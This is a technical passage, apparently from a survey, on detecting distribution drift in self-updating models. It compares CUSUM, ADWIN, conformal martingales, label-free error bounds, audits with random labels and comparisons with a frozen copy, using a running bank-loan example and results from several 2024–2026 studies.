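Lowering the threshold to 8 made detection reliable for jumps above 0.15, but it makes false alarms far more common. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, describe the standard CUSUM trade-off, in which raising the threshold increases the detection delay only linearly but the average time between false alarms exponentially. If that time were exactly exponential in the threshold, halving the threshold would take a CUSUM from one false alarm per million cases to one per thousand.

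Minato and colleagues therefore looked for thresholds that would detect 95% of changes and still meet a limit on false alarms. A threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, but no threshold worked for jumps below 0.12. When they extended the range up to 0.50, there was no acceptable threshold in most of their repeated estimates either. If the bank's model in the earlier loan example adapted as quickly as this forest, the rise in its error rate from 0.16 to 0.24 would be too small to detect.

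Noise creates a further problem because it sometimes makes the forest replace trees when nothing has changed. A new tree has had little training, so it causes a burst of errors that the external monitor wrongly flags as drift. On a stream of insect recordings with one gradual change, a Page-Hinkley monitor raised 86 alarms from the adaptive forest's errors and 7 from those of a single ordinary tree. Even at a threshold that allowed only one false alarm, at most a third of the alarms were correct.

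This problem is specific to monitors that accumulate evidence. ADWIN compares the averages of two windows, so a short but large burst of errors can be enough to trigger it. On simulated financial series, it detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest's errors, while Page-Hinkley detected none. These series had no errors before the change, so a burst was unusually easy to recognise. On the gradual insect stream, ADWIN's F1 score was only 0.06. How often ADWIN checks for a change also matters. A widely used software library runs the test only once every 32 cases by default, and an external ADWIN with that setting missed more than half of the changes with a jump above 0.35.

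A detector can stay silent for reasons other than the learner hiding a change. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) ran ADWIN on the errors of a model that forecasts cloud computing load, and updated the model only after an alarm. ADWIN never raised an alarm, so the model never adapted and could not have hidden a change that way. The errors averaged about 0.17. With 150 errors in each window and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's simplest threshold requires the two windows' averages to differ by 0.26, so the average error would have had to more than double to trigger an alarm.

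The operator can also slow the learner down. A forest of ordinary trees without internal detectors made enough errors for Page-Hinkley to catch every large change in the main test. But after a jump of 0.50, that forest's accuracy was about 0.745, compared with 0.985 for the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues suggest using the external monitor to control when the forest adapts, though they have not tested this. Blocking new trees would not be enough, because the existing trees do most of the learning.

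Mahmood and colleagues use a related design to predict radio interference. Their predictor sorts interference into levels, with boundaries set so that each level contains a fixed share of past readings. If the boundaries followed the data continuously, each level would keep roughly the same share even after the interference changed, and a monitor could miss the change. So they redraw the boundaries only after a confirmed alarm. Waiting reduces coverage. A predictor that never updated covered only 59% to 75% of readings after most changes, against a target of 99%.

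### When a missed alarm matters

If labels arrive immediately, a missed alarm may do little harm. The CUSUM roughly counts errors beyond the normal rate, so if it peaks at 33 after a change, the model has made about 33 extra mistakes. If the model has already recovered, an operator who cares only about accuracy may have nothing left to fix.

The alarm matters more if someone needs to know that the world has changed. For example, the bank might have another model that uses the same applicant data to set interest rates but does not update itself. The bank might also need to review the loans it granted while the error rate was high.

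The labels may also be wrong. Suppose a software fault starts recording repaid loans as defaults. A fast learner will soon predict the faulty labels, and its measured error will return to normal, which will hide the fault. The bank will then refuse applicants who would have repaid.

Late labels increase the harm from a change but can make it easier to detect. Suppose a bank grants 10,000 loans a year, each label takes a year to arrive, and a change raises the error rate by 0.08. By the time the first label from after the change arrives, the bank has made about 800 extra mistakes. All 10,000 predictions came from models trained only on loans from before the change, so if the bank stored those predictions, the measured error will stay high for a whole year of labels. With a tolerance of 0.01, a CUSUM reaches 50 after about 714 labels. If the bank instead scores the old applications again with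 its current model, the extra errors may disappear before the CUSUM gets that high.

### Overlapping forecasts break the guarantee

A learner can update itself using the same errors that a monitor uses to raise an alarm. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this arrangement on forecasts of electricity use, road traffic, weather and the temperature of power transformers. Three large pretrained models, kept frozen, produced the forecasts. A small Kalman filter, called the adapter, learned to correct each forecast with a slope and an intercept.

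Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps. The monitor scored each forecast by squaring its 96 errors, dividing each square by that error's predicted variance and adding up the results. It then applied a test martingale to the conformal p-values of these scores. When no fault or change was injected, the monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs of the three main versions.

One cause is that the forecasts overlap. A forecast made at step 1 covers steps 2 to 97, and the next covers steps 3 to 98, so their targets share 95 of 96 readings. A single unusual reading therefore raises 96 scores in a row. If the noise in the readings is independent and the monitor knows the true model, the correlation between scores k steps apart is

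(96 − k)/96 for k below 96, and 0 beyond that

The scores are not exchangeable. Exchangeability requires every pair to be related in the same way, but neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99 and scores 96 steps apart are independent.

The gambler profits from these runs of similar scores. In this monitor a high score gives a low p-value, and one of the bets multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5/√p. At p = 0.05 the factor is 2.24, so four such values in a row multiply wealth by 25, which is enough to trigger an alarm set at 20. If the scores were independent, any given four p-values would all be 0.05 or lower only once in 160,000 times, but when targets overlap, one bad reading can produce such a run.

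Han and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation with known parameters and no drift. When every forecast had fresh noise, the martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the random numbers that broke ties. Ville's inequality allows up to 3 on average. When overlapping forecasts shared their noise, as real ones do, the count rose to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this simulation but discards most of the evidence.

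The adapter's learning can also look like drift. In another simulation, where nothing changed, the filter started with too high an estimate of the noise, which made the scores too low. As the estimate improved, the scores rose, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. Holding the estimate fixed reduced this to between 1 and 3 runs. Letting the filter learn for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before monitoring began removed the alarms.

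Neither remedy was enough on the real data. The monitor still raised alarms in all 45 runs when the noise estimate was held fixed. Reading only every 96th score reduced this to 10 or 11 runs, but mostly because the monitor had fewer chances to raise an alarm. WATCH, which reweights the reference scores when the inputs shift, raised an alarm in every run that Han and colleagues replayed. Some of these alarms could be correct, since nobody knows exactly when real weather or traffic patterns changed, but a monitor that raises an alarm in every run is useless for deciding when to act.

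### The frozen model keeps the signal

Han and colleagues then added a constant to all readings from a fixed point onwards and compared the error signals from the adapter and the frozen forecasting model. Excluding the weather data, the adapter's average score over the first 96 steps was 1.6 to 5.5 times its earlier level. Over the next 96 steps, it was mostly back to normal or below. The frozen model's score stayed at 14 to 17 times its earlier level for at least 2,000 steps.

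The comparison used an e-detector, a betting test that aims to control the average time until a false alarm, applied to every 96th score. Within 960 steps of the change, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when monitoring the frozen model's errors and in none when monitoring the adapter's. When the change was three times as large, it raised an alarm in all 45 runs with the frozen model and in none with the adapter.

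Reading only every 96th score puts the adapter's signal at a disadvantage, because the adapter adjusts to the change within about 96 steps, so the detector reads at most one raised score. But even a martingale that read every score was no more likely to raise an alarm within 960 steps of the change than at the same point in unchanged data.

Monitoring the frozen model's errors can also produce false alarms. When Han and colleagues ran the original kind of martingale on these errors, it raised alarms in all 45 unchanged runs, although no part of the system was learning. Forecast errors on real data depend on one another even without adaptation. In unchanged data, the e-detector raised no alarm in the 960 steps after the matching point, but it averaged 0.76 alarms over a whole run. Its guarantee does not cover dependent errors, so its false-alarm rate on another stream could be very different.

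### Responses that do damage

An alarm in this system also changes the adapter by quadrupling the filter's covariance, raising its process noise tenfold and making it forget old data faster. These changes resemble the standard remedies for an overconfident Kalman filter, but they do harm if the alarm is false or the new data are bad.

The weather data contain a disturbance that lasts about three steps. In tests that gave the adapter each 96-step target immediately, the full response made its error grow uncontrollably on two of the three forecasting models, for every random seed. With TiRex, the mean squared error had reached 75 to 81 when the researchers' safety limit stopped the run. The same adapter without the response finished at 2.03, and the frozen model at 0.14.

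In separate tests, most of the damage came from the larger covariance. For a single quantity with a variance of 0.1 and a measurement noise variance of 1, quadrupling the quantity's variance raises the filter's gain from 0.09 to 0.29, so the filter moves about three times as far toward a bad reading. Over 450 runs, the error ran out of control 60 times with the full response, once with the covariance step removed, and never without a response. When targets arrived only after 96 steps, the full response caused just 2 such failures, but it still increased the error on the weather data.

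A more cautious version of the adapter had the opposite fault and kept rejecting correct information after a large sustained change. It reduced the effect of unusually large errors or ignored them. This check worked well against isolated bad readings, but it treated 34% of normal steps as unusual, compared with an intended 0.1%. After the sustained change, the adapter's error was 8.9 times that of one without the check when targets arrived immediately, and 3.3 times when they arrived late.

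Han and colleagues also connected the e-detector on the frozen model's errors to the live system. After an alarm, the adapter stopped learning for 480 steps. During the pause, the system used either the paused adapter's forecasts or the frozen model's. The table gives the median error relative to that of an adapter that kept learning, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Response | Targets | Corrupted targets | Real change |
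|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the adapter | Immediate | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| Pause the adapter | Late | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Switch to the frozen model | Immediate | 0.67 | 6.66 |
| Switch to the frozen model | Late | 0.70 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model helps if the new data are corrupted but hurts if the world has really changed, and the alarm looks the same in both cases. A bank that finds a sudden rise in recorded defaults would therefore have to check whether the records are right before switching.

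### When the frozen model is the better forecaster

The adapter beat the frozen model on 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset when it received each target immediately. But those targets include readings from up to 96 steps in the future, which no deployed system could have.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of feedback that a real system could receive. In one, the adapter received each 96-step target once it was complete. In the other, it used each new reading immediately to score the earlier forecasts of that reading. The adapter had higher error than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. Its median error was 60% higher with complete targets and 34% higher with single readings.

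Much of this loss came from forgetting too quickly. When the researchers fixed the filter's memory at about 1,000 steps, its median error with complete targets was only 5% above the frozen model's. But after the sustained change described above, the original adapter's error was between 0.16 and 0.73 times the frozen model's, except on the weather data. An operator who compared the two only on quiet data would have chosen the frozen model, which handled the change worse.

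Other methods can do better on quiet data. ORCA, a published method that learns to predict a forecaster's errors, beat the frozen model on all 12 combinations outside the weather data, even when the targets arrived late. But it did not make the alarms more reliable. A martingale on ORCA's own errors raised an alarm in all 45 runs without a change.

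## What keeps a monitor informative while the model changes?

A monitor can keep track of a model as it updates if it compares each version with something the updates cannot alter, such as a set of labelled examples, an old copy of the model or a fixed limit on the error rate. The strongest evidence that this can work without new labels comes from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. They let image classifiers adapt to unlabelled photographs using Tent and three other methods. Their monitor compared the classifiers' own uncertainty with 1,000 stored labelled examples. For every method, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images on photographs with heavy noise and raised none on clean photographs.

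### A bound on the average error rate

The method builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, in which Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a frozen model whose labels do arrive, possibly late. Before deployment, their monitor uses labelled examples to compute an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. During deployment, it computes a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate over the first t cases. It raises an alarm when

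Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, meaning that with a chosen probability it stays below the true average at every t, so the operator can check it after each case. A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues allowed U to fail with a probability of 2.5% and Lₜ with 17.5%, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%.

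This test raises no alarm for changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, distorted the digits in several ways and set the test to tolerate a 10-point rise in error. The only distortion that consistently caused alarms was moving the digits within the image, although this is arguably the mildest one to a human eye.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the bank's error rate on 1,000 stored loans is 0.16. With a 2.5% chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives

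U = 0.16 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.20

With ε = 0.05, the average must exceed 0.25, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.24 in the earlier loan example would never cause an alarm, even if every label arrived at once. Bounds that also use the variance of the errors are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the margin for 1,000 examples was about 0.025, compared with 0.04 here.

Averaging over the whole deployment causes a further delay. Even if the bank knew its normal error rate exactly, the average would have to exceed 0.21. After one year at 0.16, the error rate would have to stay at 0.24 for another 20 months to bring the average that high.

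### Counting suspicious inputs

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, removed the need for new labels, still for a frozen model. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors are, and flag every input whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. If each prediction is simply right or wrong, then

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

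An operator doesn't need labels to observe the share of inputs flagged. To estimate the error rate, Amoukou and colleagues start with that share and subtract the share flagged but right, as measured on stored labelled data. They leave out inputs that are wrong but not flagged, which can only make the estimate too low. The result is a lower bound on the error rate, provided that the share of inputs flagged but right has not grown since the stored data was collected.

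The second model only has to rank large errors above small ones, so its predictions don't have to be accurate. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier on 2014 US census data from one state and applied it to other states and years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

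### Refitting the threshold after every update

A fixed threshold can stop working when the model updates itself, because the scale of the uncertainty changes. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each new version of the model on the stored labelled examples and choose the threshold that best separates correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by F1. They measure uncertainty as one minus the maximum class probability, so they need no second model.

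In the earlier loan example, uncertainty was 0.4 for 200 of 1,000 applicants and 0.1 for the rest, with 80 wrong predictions in each group. A threshold of 0.3 flags the 200. After the update halves both values, that threshold flags nobody, and the monitor would indicate that the errors had disappeared. If the stored set contains the same mix of cases, refitting the threshold on it gives a value between 0.05 and 0.2, which flags the 200 again. Refitting corrects signal suppression when an update rescales the uncertainty but keeps the cases in the same order.

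Without refitting, the method worked badly on adapted models. When Schirmer and colleagues applied Amoukou and colleagues' version, it failed to detect heavy noise for three of five models and raised a false alarm on clean photographs for another. Averaging the uncertainty directly was no better, failing to detect the rise in error in three of four comparisons in a test with gradually increasing noise.

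Refitting requires extra computation. Running 1,000 stored examples for every batch of 32 new ones multiplies the number of predictions by about 32. A stored set of 100 examples worked almost as well, with a slight delay when the noise increased gradually. Schirmer and colleagues suggest refitting less often to save computation.

They also made a model collapse on purpose by running Tent with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. The model soon gave every image the same label, which entropy minimization can cause, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. The alarm probably depended mostly on the stored labels. With 1,000 possible classes, a model that always gives the same label is wrong on nearly every stored example. The threshold with the best F1 then flags nearly every image, stored or new. An operator could have found the same fault by measuring accuracy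 on the stored set.

The monitor failed with two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale the vector that represents each class, which at first leaves the uncertainty almost equal for all images. No threshold can then separate right answers from wrong ones, and the monitor raised no alarm under heavy noise. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector worked better as a signal. An operator who changes the adaptation method therefore has to recheck whether the signal distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

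### An assumption that only new labels can check

Schirmer and colleagues need a weaker assumption than Amoukou and colleagues do, because they keep the missed errors in the calculation. On average over the deployment, they assume that

share flagged but right, now ≤ share flagged but right, originally + share wrong but not flagged, now

Even a harmless-looking covariate shift can violate this. In the loan example, 12% of applicants are originally flagged but classified correctly, so the estimated error rate is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, safely below the true 0.16. Suppose the less confident group grows from 20% to 40% of applicants while each group's error rate stays the same. The true error rate rises to 0.22, but the estimate rises to 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. If the bank tolerates error rates up to 0.25, it gets a false alarm.

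Both sides of the inequality depend on which new predictions are right, so checking it requires labels from the shifted data. The stored labels show only how the current model does on old inputs. Schirmer and colleagues could check the assumption because their test data had labels, and it held at most time steps. The only lasting violation occurred with an unadapted model under heavy noise, for which the threshold never changed.

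The assumption protects against false alarms, but the monitor can still miss a real problem when the assumption holds. After the economic change in the loan example, the model still flags 20% of applicants, so the estimate stays at 0.08 and the monitor raises no alarm. No label-free monitor could detect this change, because the inputs have not changed.

### Matching the original entropy

Tent always pushes entropy down. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, a method that instead pushes entropy back towards the distribution it had before deployment. POEM first stores the original model's entropies on unlabelled examples. For each new input, it computes u, the rank of the adapted model's entropy among the stored values, scaled between 0 and 1. A gambler then bets on whether u is above or below one half, as in the conformal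 tests described earlier, where η set the direction and size of the bet.

The bet also determines the update. If recent entropies have been too high, η is positive, and POEM replaces the rank u with

u − (η/2) u(1 − u)

With η = 1, an entropy at rank 0.80 gets a target rank of 0.72. The model then takes a gradient step that moves its entropy towards the stored entropy at that rank. If entropies have been too low, η is negative and the target rank is higher than the original, so POEM can make an overconfident model less certain. If nothing has changed, η stays near zero and the model hardly changes.

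On undistorted photographs, POEM barely changed the model's calibration error, while the entropy-minimizing methods tended to increase it. On heavily distorted photographs, a Vision Transformer was right 51.7% of the time without adaptation, 62.2% with Tent and 67.4% with POEM. An older network was right 31.4% of the time without adaptation, 25.5% with Tent and 38.9% with POEM. On longer streams, POEM was about as accurate as other strong methods.

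Entropy matching has a weakness as a basis for monitoring, because it trains the signal to look normal. The older network's entropies came to match the original distribution almost exactly in one test, but the network still misclassified 61% of heavily distorted photographs on average. Bar and colleagues found that the gambler detected even slight distortions, but that adaptation gradually limited the growth of its wealth. The operator therefore has to record the early alarm, or watch η and how far the parameters have moved. Another option is to compute the original model's entropy on the same inputs, since matching does not affect that model.

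POEM can also react to changes that need no response. If the bank gets more applicants who are easy to classify, entropy should fall, but POEM would adapt the model to raise it. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes could cause needless adaptation. Their approach assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift.

### How many labels an audit needs

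An operator who can get some new labels can measure the error rate directly, by drawing current cases at random and counting the wrong predictions. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the measured rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 labels, a margin of 2 points takes 4,612, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. These numbers cover the worst case, so they apply to every model and kind of drift, and they don't depend on how many cases the model handles. If the bank knows that its error rate is near 0.16, the usual normal approximation gives only 207 labels for a margin of 5 points.

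The labeled cases must be a random sample of current ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which uses small audits to decide how to respond to drift, identifies uniform sampling from a recent window as the key condition for its bound on the error rate. If an operator labels only the most uncertain cases and doesn't correct for how they were chosen, the estimated error rate will usually be too high.

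Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. If 1% of predictions are wrong, a random sample of 738 cases contains about seven errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) divides the cases into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose the model is uncertain about 2% of cases and wrong on 45% of them, but wrong on only 0.1% of the rest. If about a quarter of the sample comes from the uncertain 2%, this method needs only one sixth as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The model's uncertainty affects only which cases are sampled, so if an update makes it unreliable, the error estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

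An audit can also evaluate several models with the same labels, since the label for an input shows which models are right about it. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a shared label budget this way to choose among candidate models. The bank could score the current version, last month's version and the original on the same labelled cases.

However, no audit can get an outcome before it happens. A pathologist can label an image today, but the bank has to wait to see whether its loans are repaid, and its audit can't cover the applicants it refused.

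### Correcting predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. A second model, or the deployed model itself, guesses the missing labels. The estimated error rate is

average guessed error on unlabelled cases + average (true error − guessed error) on labelled cases

Suppose the guesses imply that 12% of unlabelled predictions are wrong. On the labelled sample they imply 13%, but 18% are actually wrong. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% + 18% − 13% = 17%. If an update lowered the guessed error rate by 5 points everywhere, the estimate would be 7% + 18% − 8%, still 17%. Suppressing the signal this way doesn't change the estimate on average, because it lowers both guessed figures equally.

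The number of labels saved depends on how strongly the guessed errors correlate with the true ones. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, as noise gradually increased. The classifier's average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with labels alone and at about step 760 with the guesses added. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm in this experiment, but the model was frozen, which gave no reason to refit the monitor's threshold.

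Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions and found that better guesses led to earlier alarms. The error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at step 509 on average with guesses from a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1. This gain is useful but modest, but the false-alarm guarantee holds however accurate the guesses are.

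### Betting against a fixed limit

Podkopaev and Ramdas's average includes every case since deployment, so a long good period can hide a recent failure. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead. Let z be 1 if a prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A gambler who bets that the error rate exceeds a limit r multiplies wealth by

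1 + λ(z − r)

where the gambler chooses λ between 0 and 1/r before seeing the label. With r = 0.1 and λ = 2, a wrong prediction multiplies wealth by 2.8 and a right one by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 0.1, the average factor is 1. Six errors in 20 cases would multiply wealth by 21, enough for an alarm at 10, where the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

In the conformal tests described earlier, an update could make the bets unfair by changing the scores. Here the bet stays unfavourable as long as the current model's expected error rate, given everything so far, is no higher than r, even if a different model made the earlier predictions. Timans and colleagues tested fixed models, but the argument also applies to a model that learns between cases. The test also has no reference set that could become outdated.

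The method was tested on satellite images by training a classifier on 11 years of data and monitoring its prediction sets over the next five. The share of sets that missed the true label fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply. The method detected the change sooner than the other monitors that guaranteed a limit on false alarms, but it takes longer to detect a change that comes late. Using only recent cases shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely.

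The method needs a label for every case it bets on. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) asks how an operator should choose which cases to label when labels are limited. Suppose the operator labels every 100th case. If a change occurs just after a labelled case, the next 99 cases go unlabelled. Cao proves that no rule that chooses cases using only earlier labels can avoid a wait of about this length in the worst case. For example, suppose the limit on the error rate is 20%, the new error rate is 30%, and the probability of a false alarm in the first 1,000 cases must be at most 1%. Detection takes roughly 410 cases even if every case is labelled, and the wait adds up to 100 more.

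The operator can shorten that wait by starting to label every case when the inputs shift. The alarm still depends only on labels, because similar input shifts can have opposite effects on the error rate. Cao applied a model trained on Californian incomes to two places whose average inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Using an unreliable signal to request labels is safer than using it to raise alarms, but it can lead to unnecessary labelling. After a harmless shift, Cao's method went on to request nearly every label. Checking for concept drift requires a second rule that ignores the inputs.

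### Comparing a new version with a frozen copy

A copy of the old model reveals how much an update has changed. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so

change in error rate ≤ share of inputs on which the models disagree

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the share of decisions an update changes to approve it. If a weekly update changes 1% of a bank's decisions on current applicants, it can't have raised the error rate on those applicants by more than 1 point, and no labels are needed to show this. In the paper's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels.

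The bound is often much larger than the actual change in accuracy. In the chemical data described at the start, two versions of a model disagreed on 16.1% of molecules, although their accuracy differed by only 1.8 points. Labelling a random sample of the disagreements gives an estimate of the actual change. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of inputs, and the old model is right on 55 of 100 labelled disagreements, the new one on 35 and neither on 10. The update has then raised the error rate by about 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.35), or 2 points. In Balachandran's tests, this method took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the sample was drawn from all inputs.

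Each comparison covers only one update, so small weekly losses could add up unnoticed, as they can when a monitor resets its baseline after every retraining. Also comparing each version with the same old copy would reveal the accumulated change. Disagreement between the models can't reveal concept drift that makes both equally wrong. The frozen copy helps detect that drift only if labels become available, as they did in the forecasting tests, where its errors stayed high after the adapted model's had returned to normal.

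### Testing the monitor itself

An operator can also create a known shift and check whether the alarm sounds. Amoukou and colleagues did this by withholding some groups from the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually adding them to the monitored stream. Balachandran deliberately made some updates worse, and the alarm sounded after a median of 964 inputs.

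The bank could run such a test after every update. It could draw a random sample of stored loans in which 40% of the applicants are self-employed, and measure how much the average uncertainty rises. If the rise was 0.02 for last month's version and is 0.005 for this one, the update has weakened the signal, and the old alarm threshold may now be too high. The test needs no new labels, but it shows only how the monitor responds to shifts the bank has thought of.

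The table compares the four anchors, meaning the fixed points that a monitor can use for comparison.

| Anchor | What it reveals | Main cost | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labelled set | Damage from an update, and changes in the scale of uncertainty | Running each version on the set | Current cases stop resembling it, or the model trains on it |
| Frozen copy | How many answers the updates have changed | A second prediction for every input | It becomes so inaccurate that disagreement is no longer a warning |
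| Fresh random labels | The current error rate, including concept drift | Paying for labels or waiting for them | The model or the data change again |
| Injected shifts | Whether the monitor still responds to a known change | Designing the shifts and repeating the test | Real shifts differ from the ones in the test |

The stored set, the frozen copy and the injected shifts can all give results on the day of an update. Fresh labels take longer, but of the four, only they can reveal a change in P(Y | X) when the distribution of inputs stays the same. The operator can add labels from an audit to the stored set, as long as the model never trains on them. At the bank, even the newest loans in that set would be at least a year old.
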